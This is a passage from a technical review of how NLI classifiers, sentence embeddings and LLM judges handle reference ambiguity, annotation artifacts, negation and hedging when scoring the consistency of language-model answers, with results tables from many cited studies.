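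Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned T5-large, a Google language model, on different mixtures of five NLI datasets, and tested each version on RefNLI. They also tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra as an LLM judge, with eight worked examples in its prompt. The table gives some of the results, and the T5 mixtures it omits had contradiction precision between the extremes shown.

| Judge | Contradiction precision | Contradictions found | Neutral pairs labelled neutral |
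|---|---|---|---|
| T5, FEVER only | 6.3% | 13.6% | 66.7% |
| T5, SNLI only | 8.4% | 93.9% | 22.0% |
| T5, MultiNLI only | 10.9% | 93.9% | 42.2% |
| T5, all five datasets | 15.8% | 92.4% | 53.9% |
| T5, all except MultiNLI | 22.3% | 90.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 36.8% | 59.1% | 90.5% |

A judge that called every pair a contradiction would have a precision of 5.8%, since 66 of the 1,143 pairs are contradictions. The version trained on SNLI alone does little better. Its figures imply that it flagged about 740 pairs as contradictions, including 62 of the 66 real ones.

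These error rates are unlikely to hold on ordinary material. RefNLI contains only pairs that RoBERTa had already labelled as entailment or contradiction, so it consists largely of one classifier's mistakes, which models trained on similar data are likely to repeat. But the selection also makes the judges look better in one respect, because it leaves out contradictions that RoBERTa missed. Gemini 1.0 Ultra wrongly labelled fewer pairs as contradictions than any T5 version did, but it is several generations old, so its 37% rate is a poor guide to current LLM judges.

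The results from before Chen and colleagues selected the pairs are better evidence of a general tendency. When the RoBERTa judge compared FEVER claims with sentences from the wrong pages, it predicted contradiction much more often than entailment, for both true and false claims, although neither label should have been common there.

Chen and colleagues also tried to confirm that the training data were to blame. They removed entailment and contradiction pairs whose two sentences share very few words, reasoning that annotators must have relied on reference determinacy to label them. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and set the cut-off at 0.15. The race car pair shares only the word "a" out of 17, a similarity of about 0.06, so the filter would remove it. After this filtering,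 the T5 model trained on all five datasets labelled 69% of neutral pairs correctly, up from 54%. Its contradiction precision rose from 15.8% to 20.3%, while the share of contradictions it found fell from 92% to 85%. The data therefore seem to be part of the cause, but this simple filter removed only a small part of the problem.

How much this affects a consistency score depends on the question. If an evaluator asks for the capital of France ten times, "Paris" and "London" are answers to one question about one country, so it is correct to assume that they refer to the same thing. Putting the question in front of each answer, as semantic entropy does, makes the shared reference explicit. The assumption is riskier when the answers come from different conversations and refer to things like "this task", "the user" or "I".

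### When a hundred people label the same pair

Five labels are too few to show how far people disagree. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) therefore collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. They call the resulting dataset ChaosNLI. To keep out careless workers, they mixed in pairs with obvious answers and blocked anyone who got too many of those wrong.

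With 100 labels per pair, the most common label differed from the official one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. For example, one SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The relabelled pairs were the most disputed ones, so these percentages are higher than they would be for the datasets overall. The changed labels make up 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the full MultiNLI development set.

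The classifiers of the time were almost perfect on pairs where people agreed on the label, but barely better than chance where people disagreed. A judge's overall accuracy can therefore hide near-chance performance on disputed pairs. Pairs containing heavily hedged first-person statements, such as "I may have something like preferences", seem likely to be disputed, though ChaosNLI does not test this.

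Language models now do well enough on MultiNLI that disagreement among annotators limits what the benchmark can measure. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) read 40 of the pairs where Llama 3.1 405B's label differed from the official one and found that all 40 were at least somewhat open to interpretation. In one case, the model had chosen the same label as most of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators.

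Grammar explains very little of why people disagree about labels. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tagged the ChaosNLI pairs for words such as "not", "every", "few" and "only", which change what follows from a sentence. Sorting hypotheses by the inferences that such words license accounted for between 3% and 4% of the variation in disagreement between pairs, and a model with 20 grammatical features accounted for only 5%. For 498 of the pairs, other researchers had collected and classified annotators' reasons for their labels. About half of these pairs had at least one reason that relied on world knowledge or on what a sentence implies without stating, while about a fifth had a reason based on a conflict in logical structure. Choi suggests looking to world knowledge and pragmatic reading for the rest of the explanation, but cautions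 that ChaosNLI contains only pairs that were already disputed.

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, sort the causes of annotator disagreement into ambiguity in the text, gaps in the instructions and habits of the annotators. As an example of ambiguity, "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", unless Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from a distance. The gaps in the instructions include how to treat reference and time. In one MultiNLI premise, somebody is already halfway to the subway when they decide to walk to work. In the hypothesis, they wake up early and decide to walk instead of taking the subway. Annotators see a contradiction if they place the hypothesis's decision before the journey, and an entailment if they place it during the journey. Jayaweera and Dorr think clearer instructions could fix these gaps. That is probably true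 for new datasets, but the classifiers in use were trained on the old ones.

Chen and colleagues read 500 ChaosNLI pairs from each dataset and found unclear reference in 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MultiNLI pairs. They argue that it makes people less able to agree on whether a pair is neutral or contradictory, but their numbers don't clearly support this. They correlate the votes for two labels across pairs, and take a correlation near −1 to mean that people keep the two labels apart. For contradiction and neutral in SNLI, the correlation is −0.23 when the reference is clear and −0.61 when it is unclear. By that measure, people separated the labels better when the reference was unclear. The MultiNLI correlations, −0.03 and −0.25, show the same pattern. A simpler comparison is more convincing, and shows that the majority label was more often neutral when the reference was unclear.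 The ChaosNLI annotators had no instruction to assume a shared context, and it seems many of them didn't.

### Contradictions that an explanation removes

People often respond to an apparent contradiction by looking for an explanation that makes both statements true. If Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day, perhaps she buys it for her colleagues. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) tested whether language models can find such explanations. They used the 275 MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI that annotators most often labelled as contradictions. On average, 62% of annotators chose that label, and they were not unanimous on any pair.

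A model had to write an explanation that did not contradict the premise and that, together with the premise, entailed the hypothesis. Google's Gemma 4 31B judged both conditions. It matched the majority label on 94% of the ChaosNLI pairs from MultiNLI where at least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed. It was less reliable on the disputed contradictions, and labelled only 195 of the 275 as contradictions in the first place.

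GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 13 models, produced a successful explanation for those 195 pairs 63% of the time. One pair combines "The National Football League semifinals are set" with a claim that "they" could not disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy annotators called this a contradiction, but Chan and colleagues point out that the organisers might have fixed the dates and signed a confidentiality agreement. Every 10 additional annotators out of 100 who saw a contradiction lowered the odds of success by about 13%.

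The 63% figure is rough. Two of the researchers checked 104 explanations by hand and agreed only modestly with the judge (kappas of 0.37 and 0.39), though they agreed with each other hardly any better (0.43). Still, the experiment suggests that many disputed "contradictions" are default readings that one more sentence of context can overturn. A consistency score that compares two isolated answers leaves out any such context.

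### Guessing the label from half the pair

The audits so far concern what the labels mean. Others have looked for annotation artifacts, patterns left by how a dataset was written that give away the label without the intended reasoning. In 2018 two groups independently published the same simple test, which works like this:

1. Delete the premise from every training pair.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone.
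3. Delete the premises from the test pairs as well, and measure the classifier's accuracy.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, which is about 34% for SNLI and 35% for MultiNLI.

Whether two texts contradict each other depends on both of them. A classifier given only one should therefore do little better than always guessing the most common label, unless the way people wrote the hypotheses reveals the label.

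On SNLI and MultiNLI, classifiers that saw only the hypothesis did much better than always guessing the same label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a basic text classifier that mostly counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI, and on 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MultiNLI test sets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. They tested ten datasets in total, and the network beat the constant guess on six. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people had written a hypothesis to fit each label. There was no gain on SICK, where people judged sentence pairs that had been put together by rules.

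Crowd workers in a hurry evidently used a few tricks to write hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses often use vaguer words than the premise, such as "animal" for "dog", or drop exact numbers. Neutral ones add a purpose or a cause. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", or describe someone as "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. Some of these tricks appear in SNLI's instructions, where the sample neutral caption describes puppies running "to catch a stick".

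Williams and colleagues had already noticed the link between negation and contradiction when they released MultiNLI. About 31% of the pairs in its development set contain a negation, and 48% of those are contradictions, compared with about a third of all pairs. A negation therefore raises the odds of contradiction from 1:2 to nearly 1:1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which is useful to a classifier but far from conclusive.

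Any single word helps predict only a small share of the labels. Gururangan and colleagues list the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MultiNLI, and the most common of them occurs in only 7.6% of contradictions. They also stress that an artifact doesn't make any particular label wrong. For example, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" does contradict a premise in which she is selling them. The problem is that the training data contain too few sentences with "not" that are compatible with their premise.

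Gururangan and colleagues tested whether NLI models of the time that saw both texts used these shortcuts. They split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. These gaps suggest that the models relied on the shortcuts, but they cannot have relied on them entirely, because a model that used only the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier would have got every hard pair wrong.

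### Word overlap and other surface features

Another shortcut involves both texts. In SNLI and MultiNLI, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is often entailed by it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS from pairs for which this kind of rule fails. It covers three rules of thumb. The following examples are made up for illustration:

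- Lexical overlap: the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge."
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The teacher near the student laughed" does not entail "The student laughed."
- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the student left, the teacher laughed" does not entail "The student left."

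Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of 2019, did very poorly on HANS. This error affects a consistency score in the opposite direction from the negation shortcut. "I trust my developers more than my users" and "I trust my users more than my developers" contradict each other but contain exactly the same words. A judge that relies on word overlap might label this pair an entailment and miss the contradiction. More recent models are much less vulnerable. Madaan and colleagues tested models on five benchmarks, including HANS, and the largest models scored well above 70% on it when given a few worked examples.

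Shortcuts also appear in tools built for real use. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied six tools that score whether a summary is faithful to its source. They trained a small network to predict human verdicts from surface features alone, and used its successes and failures to sort summaries into easy, medium and hard. All six tools did worst on the hard summaries, with sharp drops for SummaC-Conv, which is built on NLI, and for an older tool based on question answering.

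Hard summaries may be harder for any method, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the tools use surface features. A second experiment gives stronger evidence, because Ramprasad and Wallace changed the summaries themselves. Adding a stock phrase with no factual content raised the scores from the NLI-based tool and several specialised ones, often by more than the difference between a less factual summarising model and a more factual one. The additions hardly changed the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which they used as an LLM judge. But when the source text contradicted well-known facts, GPT-4o-mini sometimes preferred a summary that was true in the real world but unsupported by the source. This happened in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. An LLM judge of consistency could make a similar mistake by checking whether each answer is true instead of whether the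 two answers agree.

### Data written by language models

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions. Hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT reached 86% accuracy on Mistral's data, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses.

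The models' hypotheses were more repetitive than people's. GPT-4 put the phrase "swimming in a pool" into more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all it wrote. As in the human data, negation words were a sign of contradiction. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human data did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on human ones, so GPT-4 had apparently exaggerated the patterns in the crowd workers' writing. These were 2023 models given plain instructions, and a careful developer would filter the output, but anyone who offers a new NLI judge trained on synthetic data should still report a hypothesis-only test of that data.

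### Do LLM judges take the same shortcuts?

An artifact in a dataset means that every model trained on it could have learned a shortcut, but a given judge has to be tested to find out whether it uses that shortcut. Testing is needed even for classifiers trained on MultiNLI, such as microsoft/deberta-large-mnli, and even more for a general language model that has only been prompted to compare two texts.

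de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Math Natural Language Inference*, ran such a test. Mathematicians on their team had written 279 pairs based on sentences from research abstracts, with equal numbers of entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs. The researchers then replaced every premise with the same irrelevant statement, "Right adjoints preserve limits", and asked four language models for the label. Neutral was now the right answer throughout. A judge that relied on the wording of the hypothesis would have gone on finding contradictions wherever it saw a "not". Instead, Llama 3.1 answered neutral in 96% of cases, and Qwen2, Mixtral and Gemma 2 did so in 99% or 100%.

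This result is good evidence against applying the 2018 findings to LLM judges in general. The models date from 2024, and there is no obvious reason to expect their successors to do worse. However, the test is easy because the dummy premise is unrelated to most of the hypotheses, whereas the misleading sentences in RefNLI were at least close to the topic. With the original premises restored, the same four models recognised only 57% to 72% of the neutral pairs. Among the other models that de Paiva and colleagues tested, Llama 3 labelled 35% of neutral pairs as contradictions and GPT-4 labelled 20%. Claude 3 did so for 9%.

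De Paiva and colleagues also ran a check that any evaluator can copy. If one statement contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a judge should return the same verdict when the order changes. The verdicts differed in 49 of 495 cases. (The paper describes the total as five times 93, which would be 465, but the rate is about 10% either way.) The usual non-contradiction score hides these disagreements because it averages the two orders. If a classifier gives a contradiction probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, the average is 0.50, the same as if it had been undecided both times. Reporting how often the two orders disagree takes no extra computation, since the score already needs both numbers.

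### "I have no preferences", again

Statements (a), "I have no preferences", and (c), "I prefer clear questions", contradict each other under the convention of SNLI and MultiNLI, so a judge that flags them is behaving as it was trained to. The convention assumes three things that the two sentences don't specify.

Whether two first-person statements conflict depends partly on who "I" refers to. In MultiNLI, "I" is the same person in the premise and the hypothesis, because a worker wrote the hypothesis about the premise. Two answers from a language model may come from conversations with different system prompts, so "I" may be the plain assistant in one and a character it is playing in the other. Whether the statements conflict also depends on the time they refer to. "I have no preferences" might describe the assistant in general or only its attitude to a choice the user has just offered, such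 as whether to meet on Tuesday or Thursday. The third factor is the role in which the model uses the word "prefer". An assistant giving advice on how to write prompts might mean only that clear questions get better answers. If (c) included that explanation, many readers would no longer see a conflict with (a).

The label "contradiction" can still be right despite all this. An evaluator who samples one question many times under one system prompt can reasonably adopt the convention, because most of these things are held fixed. When comparing answers across personas or tasks, however, the evaluator should give the judge the missing context and check that the judge uses it.

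The word "no" in (a) may also raise the contradiction score. In the invented figures used earlier, a classifier with (c) as the premise and (a) as the hypothesis returned a contradiction probability of 0.93. To estimate how much of this comes from the word "no", the evaluator can keep (a) as the hypothesis and replace the premise with something irrelevant, such as "The museum opens at ten." If the probability drops to 0.02, the original score depended on (c). If it stays at 0.60, much of the original score depended little on the content of (c). Controlled tests that add or remove a single negation can measure the effect more exactly.

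A judge with this fault would raise the contradiction score of every pair in which (a) is the hypothesis, including the pairs with (b) and (d), which (a) doesn't directly contradict. It would also distort comparisons between models. Some assistants routinely deny having feelings, opinions or preferences, while others answer the same questions with hedged positive statements. Assistants of the first kind would get worse consistency scores for using more negations, even if their answers never conflicted.

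## Controlled tests of negation and hedging

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one controlled feature, such as a single "not", so that comparing them shows how a judge handles that feature. A judge has to pass two kinds of test. In the first, the extra word reverses the meaning, as in "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", and the score should change a lot. In the second, the extra word leaves the texts compatible, as in "I prefer clear questions" and "I do not prefer long ones", and the contradiction score should stay low. Embeddings mostly fail the first kind. NLI judges do better on it, but a negation can make them report a false contradiction.

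### Why "not" moves an embedding so little

Encoders learn what words mean largely from the words around them. "Hot" and "cold" both appear near "soup", "weather" and "water", so they get similar vectors even though they are opposites. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) argue that this reliance on context, described by the distributional hypothesis, makes embeddings insensitive to negation. The word "not" is probably also harder to capture because it occurs in sentences about everything, so it carries little information about the topic of any of them.

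Their example uses MPNet, a popular encoder trained on about a billion sentence pairs. "Global warming is real" has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real", so the denial scores closer to the original claim than the emphatic restatement does.

A toy encoder that represents each sentence with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number represents the topic and the second is positive for an affirmed claim and negative for a denied one. A claim might then have the vector (3, 1) and its negation (3, −1). Although the second number changes sign, the cosine is still (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 because the topic number is larger.

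Common similarity datasets do little to correct this. In *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022) found that only 7.1% of sentences in STS-B, a standard set of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity, contain a negation. They read 225 STS-B examples with a negation and found that deleting it would not have changed the correct rating in 95.6% of them.

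Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested newer encoders trained on broad mixtures of data to serve many purposes. People rated the STS-B sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as almost identical in meaning to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Yet eight of nine encoders gave the first sentence a higher similarity to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie.

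Cao then repeated the comparison across the STS-B training set, using a simple program to negate the first sentence of each pair. When people had rated the two original sentences as nearly equivalent, the encoders still placed the first closer to its negation than to the second about 23% of the time. This rose to 52% for pairs rated roughly similar and 99% for unrelated pairs. Every encoder gave a sentence and its negation a cosine between 0.6 and 1. The E5 family gave cosines in that range even to unrelated pairs, so a cut-off chosen for one encoder may be meaningless for another.

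The benchmark SemAntoNeg is harder because it combines negations with antonyms. The encoder has to pick the right paraphrase from three candidates, which for "The door is open" might be "The door is not closed", "The door is not open" and "The door is closed". Eight newer encoders averaged 58.6% accuracy, ranging from 47% to 69%, while two older ones, including MPNet, averaged 33.3%, the same as guessing. gte-Qwen2-7B, an encoder built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, scored highest at 81.8%, but two other encoders built on language models got only 55% and 59%.

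NevIR tests negation in document search. Each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, and each document answers one of the queries. In an invented example, one query is "Which hotel allows dogs?" and the other is "Which hotel does not allow dogs?" An encoder passes an item only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which happens 25% of the time by chance. MPNet passes 8.1% of the time. Its score is far below chance because an encoder that ignores "not" ranks the same hotel first for both queries, so it always gets one right and one wrong.

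### Encoders trained to notice negation

Cao's remedy leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the parts of the vector that respond to negation. A cosine is a sum with one term $u_k$ for each position $k$ in the vectors. For a text $T$, its paraphrase $P$ and its negation $N$, the difference

$$v_k = u_k(T, P) - u_k(T, N)$$

shows how much position $k$ helps to tell the paraphrase from the negation. The method averages $v_k$ over some training examples and multiplies each position by a weight that grows with the average:

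$$w_k = \frac{e^{a \bar{v}_k}}{\sum_i e^{a \bar{v}_i}}$$

where $a$ controls how strongly the weights favour negation. In the toy encoder, tripling the second number turns the vectors into (3, 3) and (3, −3), and the cosine drops from 0.8 to 0. With weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples, the newer encoders' average rose from 59% to 74%. This suggests that the vectors already contained a good deal of information about negation that the ordinary cosine was drowning out.

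Other researchers retrain the encoder. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, wrote the negating program that Cao used. They combined its output with existing datasets to make CANNOT, a collection of 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negations and half paraphrases. They then made NegMPNet by training MPNet to give paraphrases similar embeddings and negations dissimilar ones. Truong and colleagues made their version, HedgeMPNet, with hedged sentences and a wider range of negations, including "nobody", "un-" and antonyms.

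The table gives results that Truong and colleagues report for all three encoders. The last five rows come from a large collection of general embedding tasks. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | MPNet | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| Document retrieval | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Clustering by topic | 43.7 | 38.5 | 36.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
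| Classification | 65.1 | 70.8 | 69.7 |
| Average over 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

Anschütz and colleagues conclude from a similar comparison that their training doesn't harm general quality. The average score falls only slightly, but retrieval drops by about seven points and clustering by about five, and a gain on classification partly offsets these losses. Some loss is expected, because a search for documents about dogs in hotels should also return documents about hotels that ban dogs.

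NegMPNet also became less sensitive to replaced names, a loss that may matter more to evaluators of consistency because two answers to a factual question often differ only in a name or a number. Anschütz and colleagues tested the encoders on translations with one deliberate error each, using a measure of sensitivity on which a completely unrelated translation scores about 1. Sensitivity to negations rose from 0.14 with MPNet to 0.65 with NegMPNet, but sensitivity to replaced names fell from 0.12 to 0.04. Sensitivity to replaced numbers was almost zero with both.

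*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether encoders could still find the matching fact-check after claims from social media were edited. Adding a negation hardly changed MPNet's retrieval score (up 0.2 points) and raised the score of MiniLM, a smaller encoder, by 3.5. Both are robust to negation by this measure, but an encoder can pass the test by ignoring the "not", because a fact-check of "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" is equally relevant to someone who denies the claim. MPNet's result is therefore consistent with its failure on NevIR.

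The worst-performing encoder, sentence-t5-large, lost 27 points when the researchers added one negation and 15 when they added two. Two negations roughly restore the original meaning, so the encoder may have been responding to what the sentence meant. An evaluator who reads that an encoder is "robust to negation" needs to check whether its score should have changed.

### How NLI judges handle negation

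An NLI judge, which sees both texts at once, can learn that "not" reverses a claim. How well it learns this depends on the training data. Hossain and colleagues counted negations in eight datasets for language understanding. In seven of them, between 0.8% and 16% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 23% to 30% in reviews, conversations and books.

Their count leaves out SNLI and MultiNLI, but *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) cites an earlier analysis that found few negations in those as well. The shortage may be mild in MultiNLI. Williams and colleagues found a negation in 31% of its development pairs, so between 16% and 31% of the individual texts contain one. The earlier analysis also found that many of the negations don't affect the label, which may be a bigger problem. A classifier can do well on such data without learning how "not"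 changes meaning. When Hossain and colleagues trained RoBERTa to decide whether a passage answers a question, its F1 score was 0.92 on examples whose negation made no difference and 0.67 on those where it did.

*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) introduces NaN-NLI, a set of 258 premise-hypothesis pairs. Most of the premises contain a negation that applies to only part of the sentence. For example, "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed" still means that she felt betrayed. Each hypothesis changes as few words of its premise as possible. The table shows F1 scores for a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI. The middle column covers MultiNLI pairs to which other researchers had added "not".

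| Correct label | MultiNLI pairs with a negation | MultiNLI pairs with an added "not" | NaN-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Entailment | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Neutral | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Most of the classifier's errors on NaN-NLI were wrong predictions of entailment, so it missed contradictions more often than it falsely predicted them. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the word-overlap shortcut, since each hypothesis repeats most of its premise. On the other two sets, the classifier did best on contradiction, which they attribute to the link between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI. This second inference is weaker, because a classifier that predicted contradiction too often would lose precision, which lowers F1, unless most of the negated pairs really were contradictions.

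In individual cases, though, a classifier has labelled consistent sentences as contradictory. For example, "I did not find his story wholly not convincing" follows from the premise "I found his story not wholly convincing", but a version of the classifier with extra training on negation labelled the pair a contradiction. Such cases, together with the success of classifiers that see only the hypothesis, make it plausible that a negation can bias an NLI judge towards contradiction. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence that embeddings miss negated contradictions.

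Training on SNLI can also leave a classifier almost unable to tell how negation changes entailment. "The man does not own a dog" entails "The man does not own a poodle", but without the "not", the entailment is reversed. The benchmark NMoNLI consists of negated pairs like this one. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on SNLI, and both scored 6% on NMoNLI, as one would expect if they ignored the "not". On ScoNe-NLI, which tests whether a model can work out what a negation applies to, they scored 63% and 64%.

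The same kinds of classifier exceeded 99% accuracy on several test subsets when trained on the benchmarks' own training data. So they can learn the pattern but don't learn it from SNLI. However, near-perfect scores on one narrow type of pair don't show that the classifiers would apply the pattern to other sentences. Tan and Blanco also tried a more general remedy, training a model to predict whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article will contain a negation. After this training, the best NMoNLI result for BERT-large or RoBERTa-large was still only 21.5%.

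Word overlap can make an NLI judge miss a contradiction, and a negation word can make it report one that isn't there, so the direction of its error probably depends on which shortcut is stronger for the pair.

### Matching the event before comparing the negation

To judge a negated pair correctly, a model has to work out whether the two texts describe the same event and whether one affirms what the other denies. "John did not visit Paris" contradicts "John visited Paris" but is compatible with "John visited Rome". Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, write this as a small formula. Let $p$ be +1 for an affirmative premise and −1 for a negated one, let $q$ be the same for the hypothesis, and let $m$ be 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't. The answer then depends on

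$$r = m \times p \times q$$

where +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. In the first example $m = 1$, $p = -1$ and $q = 1$, so $r = -1$. In the second, $m = 0$ and the negation has no effect.

Doan and colleagues tested seven small open models on simple sentences of this kind, without giving them any examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the events matched, when they differed, and when the model had to find the one relevant premise among three.

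| Model | Same event | Different events | One relevant premise in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 | 91.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 | 71.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Three of the models handle negation well. OLMo and Granite compare affirmation with denial correctly when the events match but often fail to answer "unknown" when they don't. Some of those wrong answers are presumably "false", which would be a false contradiction in a consistency check. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered "true" to almost everything, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they handle negation.

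To test whether the good models combine the two checks, Doan and colleagues intervened inside Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They identified one part of each model's internal state that tracked whether the events matched and another that tracked whether affirmation and denial agreed. Starting from a prompt with mismatched events, they replaced these parts with the corresponding parts from other prompts. In Qwen3-8B, replacing both produced the predicted "true" or "false" at least 92% of the time, whereas replacing either one alone did so less than 3% of the time. The model therefore seems to combine both signals, much as the formula describes.

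Natural sentences are harder. Doan and colleagues tested models on 155 groups of four related MultiNLI pairs in which adding or removing a negation changes the label. Qwen3-8B was right on 80% of the pairs but got all four right in only 55% of the groups. Phi-4 Mini scored 55% and 18%. These are small models, and a current frontier judge may do much better. Still, the difference between the two tests is a reason to test any judge on sentences like the ones it will score.

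LLM judges generally handle negation better than embeddings do. Truong and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, prompted to choose between the two documents for each query, got 74% on NevIR, compared with 8.1% for MPNet. Very small language models are less reliable. Tan and Blanco turned NevIR into single questions with two options, and the 1-billion and 3-billion versions of Llama 3.2 got 43% and 48%, no better than guessing.

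Anyone who makes minimal pairs for such a test should check them by hand. Rezaei and Blanco wanted to use GPT-4 and Llama 2 to add or remove negations in Wikipedia sentences, but the models kept making other changes that preserved the original meaning. The researchers suspect that the models were avoiding false statements. They wrote grammatical rules instead, which correctly reversed the meaning of 96 of the 100 sentences they inspected.

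### What is the right label for a hedge?

A negation usually has a clear effect on truth, so it is easy to determine what a judge should have answered. This is harder with hedges. Two texts can conflict in content, so that they cannot both be true, or they can differ in commitment, so that the speaker asserts one more firmly than the other. Three pairs from the preferences example show the difference.

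The statements (a) "I have no preferences" and (b) "I may have something like preferences" are compatible in content but differ in how firmly the speaker commits. An assistant could have no preferences and also be unable to rule them out, in which case (a) is true and (b) fairly describes what it knows. The phrase "something like" makes the two easier to reconcile, since a state that resembles a preference may not be one. Listeners would still object if someone said both together, because (a) rules out what (b) leaves open.

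Statement (d), "I cannot tell whether I have preferences", is about the assistant's knowledge. An assistant that has no preferences may be unable to tell, so (a) and (d) can also both be true. Asserting both is still a problem, because saying flatly "I have no preferences" implies that the speaker is in a position to know, which (d) denies. If (d) is the assistant's real view, (a) claims more than the assistant believes, and an honesty evaluation should record this as overstatement.

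The third pair is (b) with (c), "I prefer clear questions". Under Truong and colleagues' labelling rules for NaN-NLI, a premise entails a hypothesis if a speaker who asserts the premise cannot deny the hypothesis, cannot naturally express doubt about it, and would be repeating themselves by adding it. "I prefer clear questions, but I'm not sure whether I may have something like preferences" sounds absurd, so (c) plausibly entails (b). With (b) as the premise, the label is neutral because (b) doesn't specify what the preferences are about.

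| Pair | Can both be true? | Do they differ in commitment? | Suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) and (b) | Yes | Yes, (a) is firmer | Neutral |
| (a) and (d) | Yes | Yes, (a) is firmer | Neutral |
| (b) and (c) | Yes | Yes, (c) is firmer | Neutral from (b) to (c), entailment from (c) to (b) |

These labels follow from the strict definition of contradiction, which requires that if one text is true, the other is false. Crowd workers who imagined one speaker at one moment might well call the first pair a contradiction, and a judge trained on their labels would do the same. The invented classifier from earlier gave this pair contradiction probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40. Those scores are reasonable because the texts clash in commitment, but the non-contradiction formula treats them as half a contradiction in content.

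A judge also cannot detect uncertainty just by looking for hedging words. Truong and colleagues cite the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses a lot of uncertainty but contains no hedge.

### Hedges in embeddings and clusters

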